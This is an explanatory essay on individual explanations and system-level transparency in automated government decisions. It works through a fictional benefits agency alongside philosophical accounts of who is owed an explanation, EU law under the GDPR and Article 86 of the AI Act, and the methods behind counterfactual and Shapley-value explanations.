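# Individual Explanations and System-Level Transparency in Automated Government

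## What an individual explanation and a system-level account each tell you

Automated governance is the use of software, from fixed rules to machine learning, to make or largely determine decisions by public bodies. With fixed rules, a program applies a test that officials have written, such as refusing housing support to a family whose income exceeds a limit. With machine learning, a computer uses many past cases to work out a formula for scoring new ones. Either way, a person may learn from a welfare office's letter that a program refused her claim overnight.

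The words "largely determine" matter in that definition. *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* (Douglas, 2025) describes automated systems as either replacing human decision-making or supporting it, depending on their design and use. In a supporting system, the software recommends a decision and an official signs it. If the official signs nearly everything, the software has largely determined the result, and a definition limited to decisions made without a human would miss it.

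Governments adopt automated systems mostly to save money and to treat like cases alike. *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems* (Smith, 2025) gives the example of a British tool for sorting suspected sham marriages, which considerably reduced staff numbers and initial processing times. But because the software treats like cases alike, a mistake in it affects every claim that meets the faulty condition, whereas a careless official's mistakes affect only the cases she handles.

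A fictional benefits agency decides 100,000 claims a year, and its software refuses 20% of them, or 20,000. Caseworkers may overrule the software, but an outsider does not know how often they do.

An individual explanation is the reasons a public body gives one affected person for one decision. A refused claimant might learn from her letter that the agency's records put her May earnings at €1,450, that the limit for her household is €1,300, and that the agency would have paid her if she had earned no more than the limit. This is a good explanation, and it comes close to the standard in the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), which summarises a ruling by the European Union's highest court on a private credit score. Under that standard, a person must be able to understand which of her data were used in the decision and how.

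Suppose now that her payslip shows €1,250, and that the agency's payroll feed counted €200 of holiday pay twice. She spots the error, complains and wins. Hers might be the only claim with the double-counted pay, or the same fault might have caused 3,000 of the 20,000 refusals. She would receive an identical letter in either case, even if the agency were hiding nothing, because the letter covers only her claim.

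Likewise, a system-level finding may not settle an individual case. If a statistician found that 15% of refusals rested on double-counted pay, an auditor would learn a great deal. The claimant would learn that there was about a one in seven chance that her own refusal was among them, which is a reason to check her payslip but not grounds for reversing the decision.

Smith makes the first half of this point about benefits, arguing that an explanation of why someone was denied them may not reveal systemic bias in the data or the influence of private vendors. The article is an opinion piece and offers no measurements, but they are hardly necessary here. The two versions of the agency show that the gap is logical and would remain even if every letter were perfect.

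### Who reads whom

The auditor wants system-level legibility, which is the degree to which outsiders can understand how a whole system behaves, changes over time and interacts with other systems. The programme is fairly legible if a researcher can discover that the agency's refusals fall mostly on self-employed people and rose after a software update in April, but not if she can discover only the yearly total.

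"Legibility" in this sense comes from the political scientist James C. Scott, whose book *Seeing Like a State* (1998) is about governments that want to read their citizens. His essay *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010) returns to the idea with the example of a small road between Durham and Guilford, Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Both names work for residents, but an ambulance dispatcher who hears "Durham Road" can't tell which of several roads is meant, so the state calls it Route 77. Surnames have a similar history. When Florence took a census of its territory in 1427, a third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with a tenth in the countryside, where the state had less reach and neighbours didn't need one.

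A welfare programme depends on legibility of this kind. Scott gives the example of delivering benefits to people with a particular disability, where the state must first create a way to identify them. The fictional agency's claim form makes a household legible by reducing it to earnings, rent and number of children.

Here citizens, auditors and legislators try to read the state instead. Malgieri and Comandé already use "legibility" in this direction in *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists*, where it means people's ability to read the algorithms that decide about them. They add that a machine-learning system may be unintelligible even to the organisation that runs it, so an agency's own officials may be in much the same position as the public. System-level legibility extends their usage from the algorithm to the whole programme around it.

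Two of Scott's warnings still apply when citizens examine the state instead of the reverse. The first is that measuring something can change it. France once taxed houses by their doors and windows, which an assessor could count from the street, so peasants built houses with as few openings as possible, which did lasting harm to their health. An agency that must publish its average processing time could likewise improve the figure by refusing difficult claims quickly. The second warning is about power. *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010), a commentary on Scott's book, reports his view that the great planning disasters of the twentieth century came from epistemic arrogance combined with authoritarian power. Legibility made planners able to act, but they also needed the authority to do so. Auditors are in a weaker position than those planners. A state could impose surnames on its subjects,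 but a citizen who has read an agency's figures correctly cannot make the agency change anything unless some law or institution lets her.

### Explaining a system and explaining a decision

*Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of explanation. An explanation of *system functionality* covers the system's logic, significance and expected consequences, which might be set out in a requirements specification, a decision tree or a list of criteria. An explanation of a *specific decision* gives the reasons and individual circumstances behind one result, such as how much weight each fact about the person received.

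They also distinguished explanations given before a decision from those given after it. Before a decision, only the system's functionality can be explained, because there is no result yet to give reasons for. Afterwards, both the functionality and the result can be explained. In their example of credit scoring, a company can tell a customer before it scores anyone what types of data it considers and that lenders may set her interest rate by the score. Once it has scored her, it can also tell her the score, the data it used about her and the weight of each item. At the benefits agency, the earnings limit belongs in an explanation of the system's functionality, and the claimant's €1,450 belongs in an explanation of the decision.

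The distinction was meant to support a legal argument that European data protection law granted no right to the second kind. Loredan (2026), in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, reads a 2025 court ruling as arguably confirming a right to explanation, but the distinction can hold even if that argument is wrong.

In *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, Selbst and Powles replied within the year that the distinction between individual explanations and system-level accounts was "broadly useful" but less sharp than the argument required. Once built, a machine-learning model is generally deterministic, so the same inputs produce the same output unless the model changes. It also applies the same rules to every case. Anyone with a complete account of the model and the data on a claim can therefore work out the result before the agency announces it.

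This is right for a fixed rule, since a claimant who knows the earnings limit and her own recorded earnings can predict that her claim will be refused. Selbst and Powles also show how little an incomplete account of a system can explain. A list of a model's features without their weights allows some checking for errors but explains little. An account of how much each feature matters on average may explain a lot to a typical person but nothing to an unusual one.

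Their argument has limits, some of which they state. They do not claim that the law demands a complete account of any system, and a complete account of a large model would be no use to most claimants. The CJEU ruling holds that merely handing over an algorithm is not an intelligible explanation. They also accept that someone might one day find a use for randomised outputs. Language models, which commonly generate text partly at random, are such a use, and an agency that used one to assess claims might get two different answers for the same claim.

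For an auditor, however, the most important point is that a complete account of the system and one person's data are enough to work out her result, but her result and the reasons for it are not enough to work out the system. Even a complete account of a model describes only a formula, not what happened when it was applied to 100,000 real claims. The rule "refuse if earnings exceed €1,300" does not include the number of people above that limit, the faulty payroll feed, or whether caseworkers correct the outcome. System functionality, as Wachter and colleagues define it, is thus narrower than system-level legibility, because a specification would supply it, while legibility also requires a record of what the programme did.

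### Change over time

Selbst and Powles's proviso, "unless the model changes", allows for drift, which is a change over time in how a system treats similar cases. Two households with the same earnings, rent and number of children apply to the agency, one in March and one in November. The software pays the first and refuses the second, although parliament has not changed the law in between. Perhaps the supplier retrained the model on newer cases, or an official changed a threshold. The November household may receive accurate reasons for its refusal and still have no way to learn that it would have succeeded in March.

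The overall refusal rate is a poor guide to drift. Suppose that 30,000 of the agency's 100,000 claims each year come from self-employed people. Last year the software refused 6,000 of these and 14,000 of the others, which is 20% of each group. This year it refused 9,000 and 11,000, so the rate for the self-employed rose to 30% while the overall rate stayed at 20%. If the claims were much the same in both years, that change is drift. The overall rate can also rise without drift, for example when a factory closes and a different set of people applies, even though the software treats every kind of case exactly as before.

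Structural loss of human control is a cumulative decline in people's ability to set, correct or reverse what institutions do, and it may not be visible in any single decision. For example, a caseworker at the agency might at first be able to reverse a refusal on her own authority, but two years later need a supervisor's approval. The agency might then close the unit that knew how to assess claims by hand, and sign a new contract that gives the supplier control over changes to the threshold. Each step may have had a sound budgetary reason, and every refusal letter may have been accurate. Some writers on AI worry that such losses add up across a whole government, which they call gradual disempowerment. It is much harder to establish whether this is happening than whether one office has lost control.

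However, an automated programme can still be under human control. If ministers set the earnings limit, can see its effects and can change it within a week, people control the programme in an important sense, even when no caseworker opens a file. A signature on every file is weak evidence of human control if the people who sign lack the time or standing to disagree.

### Eight questions

The refused claimant can ask four questions about her own case:

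1. Which facts about me did the agency use, and are they correct?
2. How did those facts lead to a refusal?
3. What would have had to differ for the agency to pay me?
4. Did a caseworker look at my claim, and whom can I ask to change the result?

Another four concern the programme:

1. How are the 20,000 refusals distributed among different kinds of claimant?
2. What has changed since last year, in the software or in its results?
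3. Which other systems use the agency's output?
4. Who can still change the outcome, and how often does anyone do so?

The claimant may well care about the questions in the second list, and whether the agency owes her answers is a separate moral question. But she cannot work out the answers from her letter. On the third question, for example, a city housing office might treat a benefit refusal as a sign that a family can afford full rent, and the benefits agency that wrote the letter might not know this.

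The last questions on the two lists look alike but need separate answers. The claimant may have the name and telephone number of a caseworker with full power to overrule the software, even if caseworkers across the programme use that power only a dozen times a year. It can also be unclear who holds the power. Smith points out that partnerships between public bodies and private firms spread decisions across several organisations, so the caseworker who can reverse one refusal may have no say over the threshold that produced it, and the official responsible for the threshold may depend on a supplier to change it.

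An official, auditor, legislator or citizen who wants to know whether people still control such a programme therefore has to work out which evidence each question needs. The refusal letter is the obvious place to start, and it may be enough for the first three questions on the claimant's list. The four questions about the programme require evidence from many cases, from different dates and often from more than one institution.

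## Deciding who is owed an account, and why

The refused claimant and the auditor want different information from the benefits agency, but the agency need not supply information merely because somebody wants it. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whom an agency must answer to. Their answers also determine what it must say, because an explanation is good or bad only for a particular audience. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar 2022) defines explaining something as communicating information that lets an audience reach a justified understanding of it, and the information needed depends on the audience's aims and abilities. A claimant who wants next month's money needs to know the €1,300 limit and her own recorded earnings, while a legislator deciding whether to renew the programme doesn't need to know what she individually earned.

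### The person the agency refuses

Vredenburgh (2022) argues in *The Right to Explanation* that individuals have a right to an explanation. She uses a general test for rights from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in which a right limits what decision-makers may do. The limit must protect a weighty and widespread interest against a real threat, do so better than the alternatives, and impose a burden that nobody could reasonably reject.

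The interest she describes is "informed self-advocacy", people's ability to influence the rules they live under, plan their conduct to satisfy those rules, and get mistakes corrected. Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial* can do none of this because he never learns the charge against him or how the court works. She argues that an institution owes people these abilities if it is hierarchical and they cannot realistically avoid it. A benefits agency qualifies because claimants cannot apply elsewhere.

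Decision-makers would owe people two kinds of explanation. A normative explanation gives the relevant rule and the main reasons for it. A causal explanation describes what generally brings about the result people want, based on research into many people's outcomes rather than a trace of one computation. Much of the explanation an individual has a right to is therefore general.

Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that evidence of a mistake would not serve a person as well as an explanation, even if it seems easier to provide. In 2012 and 2013, Behm applied for a series of low-skill service jobs for which he was qualified and got none of them. All the applications involved personality tests, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest score. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the federal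 employment regulator. Most applicants don't have a parent with legal training. If they learned only that they had scored red, they would not know what the test was for or whether it worked, and so would not know that they had grounds to complain.

Cost is a harder problem for her. Most claimants may not understand an explanation detailed enough to be accurate, a simple one may omit the detail that matters, and one fitted to each claimant would cost the agency too much. She would therefore require only a high-level statement of the rules, and would provide free experts to help people use it. When Indiana automated its welfare system, people received denial notices for "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which document or signature was missing. Such an expert could have told them. An expert who deals with many claimants can also recognise a repeated fault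 that none of them could see alone.

The argument thus begins with one claimant and ends with somebody who looks across cases, but it still gets only part of the way to system-level legibility. Vredenburgh points to American discrimination law, under which an employer must justify its hiring practice if the statistics show a troubling pattern. Regulators use a rule of thumb that no protected group's hiring rate should fall below about 80% of the most successful group's. But somebody must already hold the statistics, and the threshold can miss large disparities. This year the fictional agency paid 70% of its self-employed claimants and about 84% of the others. Because the first figure is 83% of the second, the 80% hiring rule would not flag the gap, even though the software refused self-employed people at nearly twice the rate of everyone else.

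### The political community

Lazar starts from power. On his account, one person has power over others if she can shape their prospects, options and attitudes while they cannot do the same to her. Using such power to govern puts pressure on individual liberty, equal standing and collective self-rule, even when the decisions are good, as they might be under a benign dictator. So besides getting good results, those who govern must exercise power in the right way, which he calls procedural legitimacy, and have the right to exercise it, which he calls proper authority.

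He derives a publicity requirement from these two conditions. Reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine that the people governing them do so legitimately and with authority. Citizens cannot hold officials to their limits if they cannot tell whether officials keep within them. Authority comes from authorisation, which resembles consent. Consent is worth little if the person giving it does not know what she is agreeing to, and she can hardly withdraw it if nobody can tell whether it is still in force.

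His example is a town that decides to appoint 100 special litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies them, but it works in secret and keeps no record. The next day a constable orders you to pick up litter you did not drop. If she had genuine authority, her order would give you at least some reason to obey and bystanders a reason not to interfere. But she can't show that anybody appointed her, and nobody can check. He concludes that the town tried to give her authority and failed.

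The example supports only a demand for proof of authority. The constables lack proof of appointment, and a public list of the 100 names would solve that problem completely, without anyone needing to know why the computer picked these residents over others. The equivalent at the benefits agency would be a record of who set the earnings limit, under what power, and who allowed the supplier to alter the software in April. Lazar does ask for such an audit trail, running from each decision back to the citizens who authorised it. His other demands need the separate premise that power must be exercised under public rules and consistently across like cases, and corrected when it is not. On that basis, he wants officials to be able to show which rules the software applied, whether it used appropriate evidence, whether a small change in the data would have reversed the result, and what part each person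 played. None of this requires an account of the model's internal mathematics.

Since the community confers the authority, the agency owes its explanation first to the community, even when the person refused has no complaint. Suppose the supplier lowered the earnings limit on its own initiative, and the new limit happened to be better policy. A claimant whom any sensible limit would have excluded may have suffered no wrong, but every citizen has lost some control over who makes the rules. It also follows that the agency need not write an explanation of every decision. It must be able to produce one on request, and it may often meet this requirement by explaining the decision system as a whole. This gives Lazar an answer to the worry that explanations help people game a system, because the agency can show its fraud checks to elected representatives in private.

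Medicine raises a more awkward objection, because most patients would prefer a treatment that works to one that doctors understand. He accepts this for medicine, because trials can measure whether a treatment works, and patients have reason to trust their doctors and want the same thing they do. Government software often meets none of these conditions. If a judge detains a defendant because a program predicts that he will be rearrested, nobody can find out what he would have done if released.

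Defenders of opaque medical software go further, comparing it to drugs such as lithium. Doctors have long prescribed lithium without knowing exactly how it works, and the public can accept this because of clinical trials and regulation. Defenders argue that such safeguards can also justify at least lower-risk software whose workings nobody can explain. A strict legal requirement for explainable models might exclude the more accurate ones, and there is some evidence that explanations make users more likely to follow a model when it is wrong.

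The comparison with drugs applies to benefits only in part. A trial can establish whether a drug works by observing patients, without any theory of the drug. A claimant's entitlement to money depends on the rule that parliament enacted, so nobody can test the agency's refusals without knowing that rule. The analogy is closer for a tool that only picks claims for a fraud check, since investigators can find out whether the claims were fraudulent. In any case, the objection is stronger against people who insist on explainable models than against Lazar, who does not. Trial results and a regulator's reasons are themselves an account of a system, and somebody has to make them available.

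Brinkmann (2023), in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy*, challenges the deeper assumption that ordinary people can find out whether their government is legitimate. He writes about political power in general rather than software. He imagines Smith, a talented working-class student of colour at an elite college, whose tutors judge him more harshly and support him less than his peers, until his work suffers and he drops out. The dean sees only tough love and banter, and Smith himself may conclude that he lacked the talent. The injustice is real and institutional, yet people of average ability who are close to it cannot feasibly discover it. Injustice can defeat legitimacy, so legitimacy may be just as hard to detect. If this is right, a government can be legitimate even though its citizens cannot tell, and Lazar is wrong to conclude that a government is not legitimate if its community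 cannot establish that it is.

Brinkmann could give up that inference and keep most of his conclusions. Legitimacy may depend on some facts that citizens cannot learn, but that would not entitle officials to withhold facts that citizens could learn. The dean might have learned from the college's own figures on marks and departures what he could not see in any one student. Brinkmann's argument does count against an agency that offers full disclosure as proof that it governs legitimately.

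### Justifying the system

An audience may understand a system perfectly and still be unable to do anything about it. Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, therefore begin with accountability. An institution is accountable when it must justify its conduct to someone who can impose a sanction if the justification is inadequate, and explanations are valuable only insofar as they help hold it accountable. Suppose you wake up paralysed after a car crash and ask why it happened. The investigator has left a report about centrifugal force and the molecular structure of the bodywork. The report may be true, but you want Ford to justify why your wheel came off a month after it serviced the car. They argue that describing a machine-learning model to someone who was refused because of it repeats the investigator's mistake.

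On their view, the institution should justify its own choices to a regulator with the time, skill and power to judge them. The regulator would ask about the procedure's goals, why the institution chose to predict this outcome rather than another, how it assembled the training data, which features it left out, and how human discretion and automated output interact. Bias and discrimination are another reason to prefer a regulator, because they generally become visible only across many decisions.

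Gillis and Simons have private institutions in mind, and their argument needs some care when applied to public ones. A bank is separate from its regulator, but a benefits agency and its regulator may depend on the same minister, who would be embarrassed if the regulator exposed the agency's failures. Gillis and Simons acknowledge that a regulator can solve a problem of control without being democratic, but they set that difficulty aside.

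In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk asks governments to give a "system-level justification" to the public rather than to a regulator. Officials would defend the goal they set for a system, the way its makers trained it to reach that goal, and the resulting distribution of benefits and burdens. The standards for judging this defence are political, so citizens argue over them as they would over a budget instead of simply taking them from existing law.

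Pamuk objects to the usual alternatives because of who gains power from them. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ in a person's case for the outcome to change, and engineers can produce one without examining how the model works. It helps people get what they want, but in her view it does so by directing them. She imagines a child-protection algorithm that instructs parents to attend appointments, accept mental health treatment, give up alcohol and move house in order to keep their child. Parents could hardly decline, and they could not question the advice, because it comes without reasons. Usually several changes would reverse a decision, and whoever selects the ones to mention gains influence over how the family lives. Parents who comply also make the model's predictions more accurate, which makes the system harder to reform.

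One might reply that the power lies in the decision, not the explanation, since parents who heard nothing would still risk losing the child and would have fewer ways to prevent it. Pamuk grants that a correct counterfactual widens people's options, but insists that they remain subject to the system that supplies it. The reply seems right when the condition is a public rule. If the agency tells a claimant that it would have paid her at €1,300 or below, she can dispute that limit with her member of parliament. But if she could have secured payment either by working fewer hours or by claiming a childcare deduction she had overlooked, an agency that mentions only the hours steers her towards lower pay, and she has no way of knowing it.

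Technical transparency shifts power towards experts. A description of a model's structure and weights means little to most citizens, and often little to officials, so both rely on specialists to interpret it. Many of these specialists work for the companies that designed the systems, and they choose what to emphasise. Even an exceptionally open system may leave the public no better informed. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool scores the risk to children referred to a county welfare office in Pennsylvania. The county released much of its data, described its methods and commissioned outside evaluations, but researchers still disagree about whether the tool is racially biased. According to Pamuk, county officials have never defended the value judgements behind it in a public forum that could reach the families most affected.

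Her best evidence is the algorithm that the UK government used to assign A-level grades, on which university places depend, after it cancelled the exams during the Covid-19 pandemic. The algorithm, which she notes was not machine learning, drew on each school's past grades and on students' rank within the school. Nearly two in five students got worse grades than they had expected, and strong students at big state schools lost most. A counterfactual explanation would have shown such students that they needed a higher rank. A list of variables would have revealed that school size mattered, but not whether it should have. On her account, the government helped instead by stating its aims of reducing grade inflation and keeping the distribution close to past averages. The public could then connect those choices with the losses at state schools. Protests followed, and the head of the exams regulator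 and the most senior civil servant in the education department lost their posts.

The case may make her theory look stronger than it is. The whole cohort received their grades together and could compare them with the grades they had expected, so people had a grievance before they had studied anyone's reasons. The benefits agency sends its refusals one at a time, to people who may never meet. A minister's justification might achieve much less there unless the agency also published who had lost out.

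Pamuk uses the same case against Lazar. The education secretary had authorised the algorithm, it followed rules, and it did not discriminate on any legally protected ground, so she thinks it would have passed his tests. She calls his approach "forensic", meaning that it judges conduct by settled standards, as a court would. This seems a little unfair. He wants the value judgements in a system's design made public so that citizens can object to them, and his principle of treating like cases alike would arguably rule out an algorithm that gave equally able students different grades because of their schools. He also worries, against her view, that an official can offer an excellent justification that had nothing to do with how the decision was made. Only an explanation of what actually happened guards against that.

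Another risk of political standards is that a majority may be content with a system that burdens an unpopular minority, and benefit claimants are rarely popular. Pamuk keeps court challenges available for rights violations, which gives claimants some protection, but only by the forensic route.

### Answering both

Some legal scholars argue that both the individual and the public are owed an account, because three kinds of concern lie behind calls to regulate algorithmic decisions. Dignitary concerns are about respecting a person's dignity and autonomy. Justificatory concerns are about whether the reasoning behind decisions is legitimate. Instrumental concerns are about harmful consequences such as error and bias. An audit that found and fixed the double-counted holiday pay would address an instrumental concern, but the claimant might never learn why the agency had refused her in May. A letter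 explaining the refusal to her, however good, would not correct the payroll feed.

On this view, only individual rights can fully address concerns about dignity and justification, while system-wide regulation is needed to prevent errors and bias, often through partnerships between public bodies and private firms. The two approaches also depend on each other. These partnerships will fail, the argument goes, unless the public and the people affected can hold them to account, and individual rights are one way to do that.

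Gillis and Simons imagine Facebook offering a tool that shows users how their feeds would change if they were of another race or lived in another state. They worry that users might feel the company had explained itself and stop asking why it distributes information as it does. This is conjecture, and the opposite seems at least as likely with government benefits, where a claimant who discovers a wrong figure has good reason to ask who else it has affected.

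The agency may also owe the claimant due consideration, which an explanation does not supply. Pamuk cites Grant, Behrends and Basl (2025) on how algorithmic systems can fail to give such consideration to the people they decide about. If the claimant has a right to it, neither a low error rate across the programme nor an accurate letter about a claim nobody thought about satisfies that right. Those who hold a purely system-level view have to explain why consideration does not matter or include it in their view. They could answer that consideration need not mean a human reading every file, since officials who designed a rule with people like her in mind may have considered her more seriously than a caseworker who spends ninety seconds on each claim.

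### What the benefits agency would have to do

On Vredenburgh's view, the agency must state the earnings limit and the reasons for it in terms that claimants can use, tell them what generally keeps a household eligible, and give them free expert help. She says this help would be of little use without an appeals process. An adviser who met five claimants with double-counted holiday pay might well identify the fault. But the agency would not owe anyone a breakdown of its 20,000 refusals until someone had evidence of unfairness.

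Lazar would want to know who authorised the April update. The agency would need records that link the limit, the data and the supplier's changes to people entitled to decide on them, and a general account that a competent citizen could follow. An investigator could use those records to trace the payroll fault, but only once somebody went looking for it. Defenders of opaque software would instead ask the agency to test rigorously how often the system's decisions are wrong, both before and after adopting it.

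Gillis and Simons would require the agency to answer to a regulator that could penalise it. The regulator would ask why the agency relied on that payroll feed and whether it had checked the data, which is probably the quickest way to uncover the holiday pay. Citizens would gain less if the regulator kept the answers to itself.

On Pamuk's approach, a minister would appear at a public hearing to explain why the refusal rate for self-employed people rose from 20% to 30%. She would also have to say how many eligible people the government was prepared to refuse to avoid paying one ineligible person. A hearing suits the treatment of the self-employed, which reflects choices that someone can be asked to defend, much better than it suits an accidental fault in a payroll feed.

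Combining individual rights with system-wide regulation would require both the adviser and the regulator, and they would need to share their findings. The regulator could use the adviser's five cases to decide where to look. If the regulator then found 3,000 refusals with the same fault, the agency could write to the other 2,995 people to say they had grounds to appeal.

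## Obtaining and reading the explanation of one decision

European Union law gives a refused claimant two routes to an explanation. One is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since 2018. The other is Article 86 of the AI Act, a 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. They cover different decisions, and for now the GDPR is safer to rely on against a benefits agency.

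### The right under data protection law

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards. Article 15(1)(h) lets the person ask whether automated decision-making took place, and entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences for her.

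A benefits agency will normally rely on the legal authorisation exception. Article 22(3) guarantees that a person can have a human intervene, state her point of view and contest the decision, but its wording covers only the contract and consent exceptions. A benefit claimant may therefore have to look for those safeguards in the national statute that authorised the software. Her right to information under Article 15(1)(h) is more secure because it does not depend on which exception the agency uses.

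The word "solely" is a bigger difficulty, since an agency could have an official sign each refusal and then deny that the decision was automated. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. It held that producing a credit score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to contract with someone. Nannini notes in *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* that this broad reading helps to prevent circumvention. A benefit claimant could argue by analogy that a supplier's score decided her claim if caseworkers almost always follow it. But she would have to show that they do, and her own file does not reveal how often caseworkers depart from the score. She may therefore need a statistic about the whole programme to establish a right to an explanation of one decision.

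Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* points out that the SCHUFA judgment did not settle how much a person must be told. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company pleaded trade secrecy, but a federal court ruled against it in October 2019. The company had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weighting, which did not let her understand how it had arrived at her score. It supplied nothing further, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had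 already done enough. CK took the city to court, and the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025, more than five years after the federal court's decision.

The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) contains "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result. This right covers both system functionality and the specific decision, which Wachter and colleagues had treated as separate categories. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. Neither a bare formula nor a detailed account of every step is sufficient, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a system does not excuse a failure to explain it. For a profile like CK's, the Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result.

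The case also raised the problem of checking whether an explanation is true. The information CK received showed that she had very good credit, but the operator had refused her because of her actual profile. An expert appointed by the Vienna court proposed that the company give her the formula, the value it had assigned to each factor, and a list of the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With that list, CK could have compared her treatment with other people's.

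The Court of Justice did not require every explanation to include such a list. If a company believes that the information includes trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot rule out access to trade secrets in advance, as Austrian law did. A benefits agency therefore cannot refuse access just by citing its supplier's commercial confidentiality. But the claimant may still not see the comparison with other cases, even if a judge does.

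These rights may change. The European Commission's November 2025 package of digital reforms covers both the GDPR and the AI Act, according to the law firm DORDA (2026). The draft would reword Article 22 from a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions to a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. Only the AI Act part has become law. usd's *Digital Omnibus on AI* predicts agreement on the rest in the first half of 2027, and the present Article 22 applies in the meantime.

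### Article 86 and its starting date

Article 86 covers decisions that Article 22 misses, because it applies even if an official made the decision with an AI system's help. It entitles a person to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, an anonymous compliance guide, the duty falls on the body that uses the system, not on its supplier. The duty applies to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, except critical infrastructure. The list includes assessing eligibility for essential public benefits. The Act's definition of AI leaves out programs that only carry out rules written by people, so software that applies a fixed €1,300 earnings limit may fall outside Article 86, although the GDPR right does not exclude it.

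On a plain reading, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. The European Union's AI Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain most of the requirements for high-risk systems. For Annex III systems, these now start on 2 December 2027. The Omnibus does not amend Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, and Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general date did not move. Before the Omnibus passed, the Austrian Sozialministerium's *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion on Article 86, gave the same date for most of the Act's remaining provisions, subject to any changes the Omnibus might make.

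An agency could dispute this reading by arguing that no system is high-risk before December 2027, because the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is itself in the postponed part of Chapter III. It could also cite the amended Article 111(2), which exempts high-risk systems already in service when the Chapter III rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. It is uncertain whether a court would let that grace period delay a right belonging to the person affected. A practical obstacle is that the agency is supposed to build its explanation from the supplier's instructions for use, and the supplier's duty to provide these is also postponed.

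A claimant writing to an agency in October 2026 should cite both laws and ask for a copy of her data, including any score. She should also ask who or what produced it, how it led to the refusal, and what difference other data would have made. She will not find these answers in the system registrations and impact assessments that the AI Act separately requires.

### How software produces an explanation

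Suppose the fictional agency also pays a hardship grant, and its software scores each application from three facts:

$$\text{score} = 30 + 6 \times \text{children} + 0.04 \times \text{monthly rent} - 0.02 \times \text{monthly earnings}$$

A claimant has two children, pays €700 in rent and earns €1,100. Her score is 30 + 12 + 28 − 22 = 48, and the pass mark is 50. A machine-learning model might use hundreds of facts and be far too complicated to write on one line, but the agency could explain its output with the same methods.

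To produce a counterfactual explanation, the software looks for the smallest change in her facts that would have brought her score up to the pass mark:

$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x'} \sum_{j} \frac{|x'_j - x_j|}{s_j} \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \geq 50$$

In this formula, $x$ stands for her facts, $x'$ for an altered version of them, and $f$ for the scoring formula. $s_j$ is the typical spread of fact $j$ among claimants, which puts amounts in euros and numbers of children on a common scale. The software alters her facts, scores each version, discards those that still fail, and keeps the one that differs least from her actual facts. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed explanations of this kind in 2017, with a version of the search suited to complicated models.

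Any one of three changes would have got her the grant: €100 less in earnings, €50 more in rent, or another child. If earnings typically vary by €400 among claimants, rent by €100 and family size by one child, dividing each change by its typical variation gives 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The software picks the smallest, so her letter says that she would have received the grant if she had earned €1,000. Without the scaling, the changes would count as 100, 50 and 1, and the letter would say that she needed a third child. So somebody has to choose the scale and which facts the search may alter, and these choices raise Pamuk's worry about steering people.

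A feature attribution divides the score among the facts that produced it. One common method uses the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it shares out a team's winnings among the players. The calculation needs a starting point, usually the average claimant. Suppose she has one child, pays €600 in rent and earns €900, for a score of 42. The software replaces these facts with the real claimant's facts one at a time and records how far each replacement moves the score. It does this in every possible order and takes the average for each fact:

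$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the full set of $n$ facts, and $S$ is any group of them that leaves out fact $i$. $v(S)$ is the average score when the facts in $S$ are the claimant's own and the rest come from other claimants. The term in square brackets is the effect of adding fact $i$ to $S$, and the fraction is the share of all orderings of the facts in which the facts before $i$ are exactly those in $S$.

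For the hardship grant, her children add 6 points, her rent adds 4 and her earnings subtract 4, which takes the score from 42 to 48. The order of the facts makes no difference here because the formula adds them up. It would matter in a model that penalised earnings more heavily in small families. Twenty facts can be ordered in over two quintillion ways, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of orders.

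The contributions also depend on the starting point. If the agency compares her with successful claimants, who on average have two children, pay €750 in rent and earn €700, the starting score is 58. Her children then contribute 0, her rent −2 and her earnings −8. Both attributions are arithmetically correct, but the comparison with successful claimants is probably more useful to someone who wants to know why she was refused.

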